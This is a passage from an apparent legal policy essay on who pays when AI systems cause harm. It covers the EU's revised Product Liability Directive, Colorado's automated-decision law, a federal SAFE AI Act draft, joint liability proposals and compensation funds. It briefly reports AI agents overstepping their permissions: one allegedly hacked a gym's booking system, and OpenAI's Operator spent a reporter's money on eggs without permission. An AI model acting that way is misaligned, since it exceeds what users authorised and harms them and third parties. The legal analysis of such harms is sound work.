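In the European Union, companies that are liable for the same damage from a defective product are jointly and severally liable. From 9 December 2026, products will include software, and therefore AI systems. Both rules are in the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853; Council of the EU, 2024). Under article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability, but a court may reduce it, even to nothing, if the injured person was also at fault.

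If a European court found the driver-assistance system in the worked example defective, it could reduce the developer's liability by the victim's 20% share of fault but not by the user's 50%. The developer would owe 80% of the loss even if the user had no money. National law might let the developer recover the user's share from him, but the developer, rather than the victim, would bear the risk that he could not pay.

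The same rule would have stopped a European court from subtracting George McGee's 67% share of the fault in *Benavides*, if the court had found his Tesla defective. Tesla would also have struggled to argue that his lapse was unforeseeable, because the directive's preamble gives a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of misuse that a maker should foresee.

Under the preamble, the maker also owes the full amount when a criminal exploits a security weakness that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. But a victim who carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm may receive less.

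Joint liability and the rule on third parties were both in the 1985 directive that this one replaces, as a table at the end of the new directive shows. The main changes are that software now clearly counts as a product and that victims can seek compensation from more kinds of company.

The longer list of companies helps victims when the manufacturer is abroad and hard to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if neither exists, against a firm that warehouses and ships the product. A distributor that cannot name any of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked becomes liable itself.

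A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product also counts as its manufacturer. A deployer that sells an assistant under its own name could therefore owe a victim's entire loss, and so could the developer of a defective model inside the assistant. Neither could use its terms of service to limit what it owes the victim.

### Which countries are ready

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", so a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

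A directive generally binds companies only through national law, and many countries will probably miss the deadline for passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly visible progress.

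Germany's parliament passed a new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November, according to another law firm's survey, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Both drafts keep joint and several liability, and Bulgaria's would apply retroactively if its parliament passed it late. Until these countries pass their new laws, victims there may have to argue about whether the old law covers software.

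### Money lost to an AI agent

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. The accountant's client, who lost $100,000 to fraud, would recover nothing under it, because it does not cover purely financial loss and a thief who copies tax files does not destroy or corrupt them.

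This is a large gap for AI agents, because much of the harm they do will be financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive will not make sellers of agents repay lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. A victim can still sue for negligence under national law but must prove carelessness, and some countries, including Germany, restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm.

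In 2022, the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made some of these negligence claims easier to prove, but it withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act is a poor substitute for a right to compensation because it mainly sets out what companies must do before and after releasing a system.

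### Colorado and the SAFE AI Act

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault among developers and deployers, but only in suits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

Suppose a lender uses a vendor's scoring tool that unlawfully rejects applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant loses $100,000, and a court finds the vendor 60% at fault and the lender 40%. The vendor then goes bankrupt. Colorado's general rule is that each defendant pays only its own share, so if that rule applied, the applicant would collect $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the lender would owe all $100,000.

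Relative fault is easier to defend here than in cases with careless users or attackers, because both defendants are businesses that the applicant can identify. But the lender can check a vendor's finances and insurance before buying its tool, and the applicant cannot, which is a good reason to make the lender bear the risk of the vendor's bankruptcy.

A federal discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. This seems to cover the Australian agent that allegedly hacked a gym's booking system, since its user had only asked for a place in a class. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the user intends what the model does and the developer does not. The draft is not law, and its effect on victims would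 depend on whether a developer could reduce its liability by the user's share of the fault.

### The case for joint liability in generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change. Two or more parties would be jointly and severally liable if they deployed or used a generative AI system without reasonable care and together caused a harm that a court cannot divide. The change would matter most in states where each defendant normally pays only its own share.

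Their argument starts from the mock-juror experiment, in which people who could no longer blame the AI often moved its share to the user or the victim. Users usually have less money than deployers, so the victim may never collect the share that moves to the user. The table shows what happens to the leaked manuscript's author if the loss is $100,000 and the user cannot pay. The juror first gives the victim 10% of the fault, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%.

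| Who takes over the AI's 15% | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| User | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Victim | $40,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability removes the difference between the first two rows but not the third, because the victim's own share always reduces the claim. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. By their looser measure, blame moved to the victim alone in 23 of 97 answers (24%). In a state with contributory negligence, moving even one percentage point of blame to a blameless victim would end the claim, and joint liability would not help.

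Joint liability could also lead jurors to invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The experiment is mildly reassuring, since learning the rule raised the share of answers that gave the deployer some fault by only an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). The interval rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The participants also didn't learn whether the user could pay, whereas real jurors can easily guess that a software company has more money than its customer.

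This kind of exception has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make careless defendants pay only their own shares but keep joint liability for certain spills of hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Justice Roger Traynor's argument in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A user who can't pay a judgment is unlikely to have bought much insurance, and a victim can't spread the cost at all.

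### A slightly careless firm and someone else's wrong

The obvious objection is that a firm with a tiny share of the fault, like the motel owner in *Santelli*, might have to pay almost the whole loss, perhaps because of someone else's crime.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the criminal cases by limiting their proposal to unintentional acts, so it would not help victims of prompt injection or jailbreaks, whose attackers are among the least likely to pay. Those victims would still depend on section 14 of the Restatement, or a similar state rule, to make a careless company cover the attacker's share.

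A careless developer can be a but-for cause of the entire loss even if its share of fault is small, which weakens the objection to making it pay the full amount. Joint liability never makes defendants together pay more than the total loss. It only determines whether a careless company or the victim bears the risk that another wrongdoer cannot pay, and a blameless victim has the better claim to protection.

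That reply is less convincing for tiny shares. Jurors' percentages are imprecise, so jurors who assign 1% may mean "not much, if anything". Under joint liability, a company that should have received 0% could owe the entire loss because of that one point.

A minimum share of fault, such as Oregon's, protects companies from this but creates a new threshold. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000, the user is insolvent, and the jury divides all the fault between the user and the developer. The developer would pay $25,000 if its share were 25% but $100,000 if its share were 26%, and jurors are no better at telling those two shares apart than at telling 49% from 50%.

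Joint liability is most dangerous for small companies, since one large judgment could bankrupt them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal may slow down small developers and deployers, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it. The European directive gives small software makers some protection. A carmaker that builds a small firm's software into its cars can agree by contract not to recover from that firm any compensation it pays. An injured person could still claim full compensation from either company.

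### Paying the victim first

Insurance can protect the victim without making one careless company cover an insolvent party's share alone. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act does this for self-driving crashes by requiring the car's insurer to pay first and letting it recover the money later. The insurer, which has lawyers and can wait, takes over the dispute about fault from the victim.

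The British Act also covers rule-breaking by the car's owner. If the owner does not install a software update they should know is safety-critical, the policy may exclude or limit the owner's own claim. The insurer must still pay an injured bystander, but the policy may let it recover that money from the owner. If the owner cannot pay, the insurer bears the loss and all its customers pay slightly higher premiums.

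In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people hurt by uninsured and untraced drivers. Many American drivers instead buy their own cover against uninsured drivers, so the potential victim pays the premium. No comparable system exists for AI assistants in general, and a company can connect one to its clients' files without any insurance for what it might do.

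A no-fault fund goes further and compensates victims without determining who was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls such funds the "net", alongside tort liability as the "stick" and immunity in return for safety measures as the "carrot". Haykel gives the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which in February 2025 spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged it into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. No one would go to court over $31.43 to establish whether giving it that access was careless, but a fund could refund him.

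Larger funds exist for other kinds of harm. New Zealand's accident scheme pays for injuries no matter who caused them, and in return people mostly cannot sue for compensation. In the United States, a tax on vaccines pays for a fund that compensates people with certain injuries. This fund is manageable partly because officials keep a list of the injuries they presume each vaccine caused. AI systems can cause harm in so many ways that a similar list would cover only some of them.

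A fund also has to deal with fraud. Someone could send money to a friend, claim that hidden instructions had hijacked an assistant, and ask for a refund. Agent logs would help expose some false claims. Making claimants bear the first few hundred dollars of a loss would discourage small false claims, but it would also exclude small genuine losses such as the eggs.

Funds weaken deterrence if every company pays the same levy, because a careless developer then saves money on safety while others share the cost of its failures. Charging more to companies with worse claims records would help. Letting the fund sue careless companies after it has paid would also help, and would make it work much like the British insurers.

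A more modest fund could cover only what victims cannot collect. In the worked example, the developer would pay its own $30,000 and the fund would pay the insolvent user's $50,000, so the victim would receive $80,000. If a million people used such systems and ten victims a year each failed to collect $50,000, an annual levy of 50 cents per user would cover the shortfall. This largely answers the complaint about slightly careless firms, since no single company would pay the insolvent user's share. Under the European directive, member states may, but need not, use existing funds or create new ones to compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. Preferably, these funds would not use public money.
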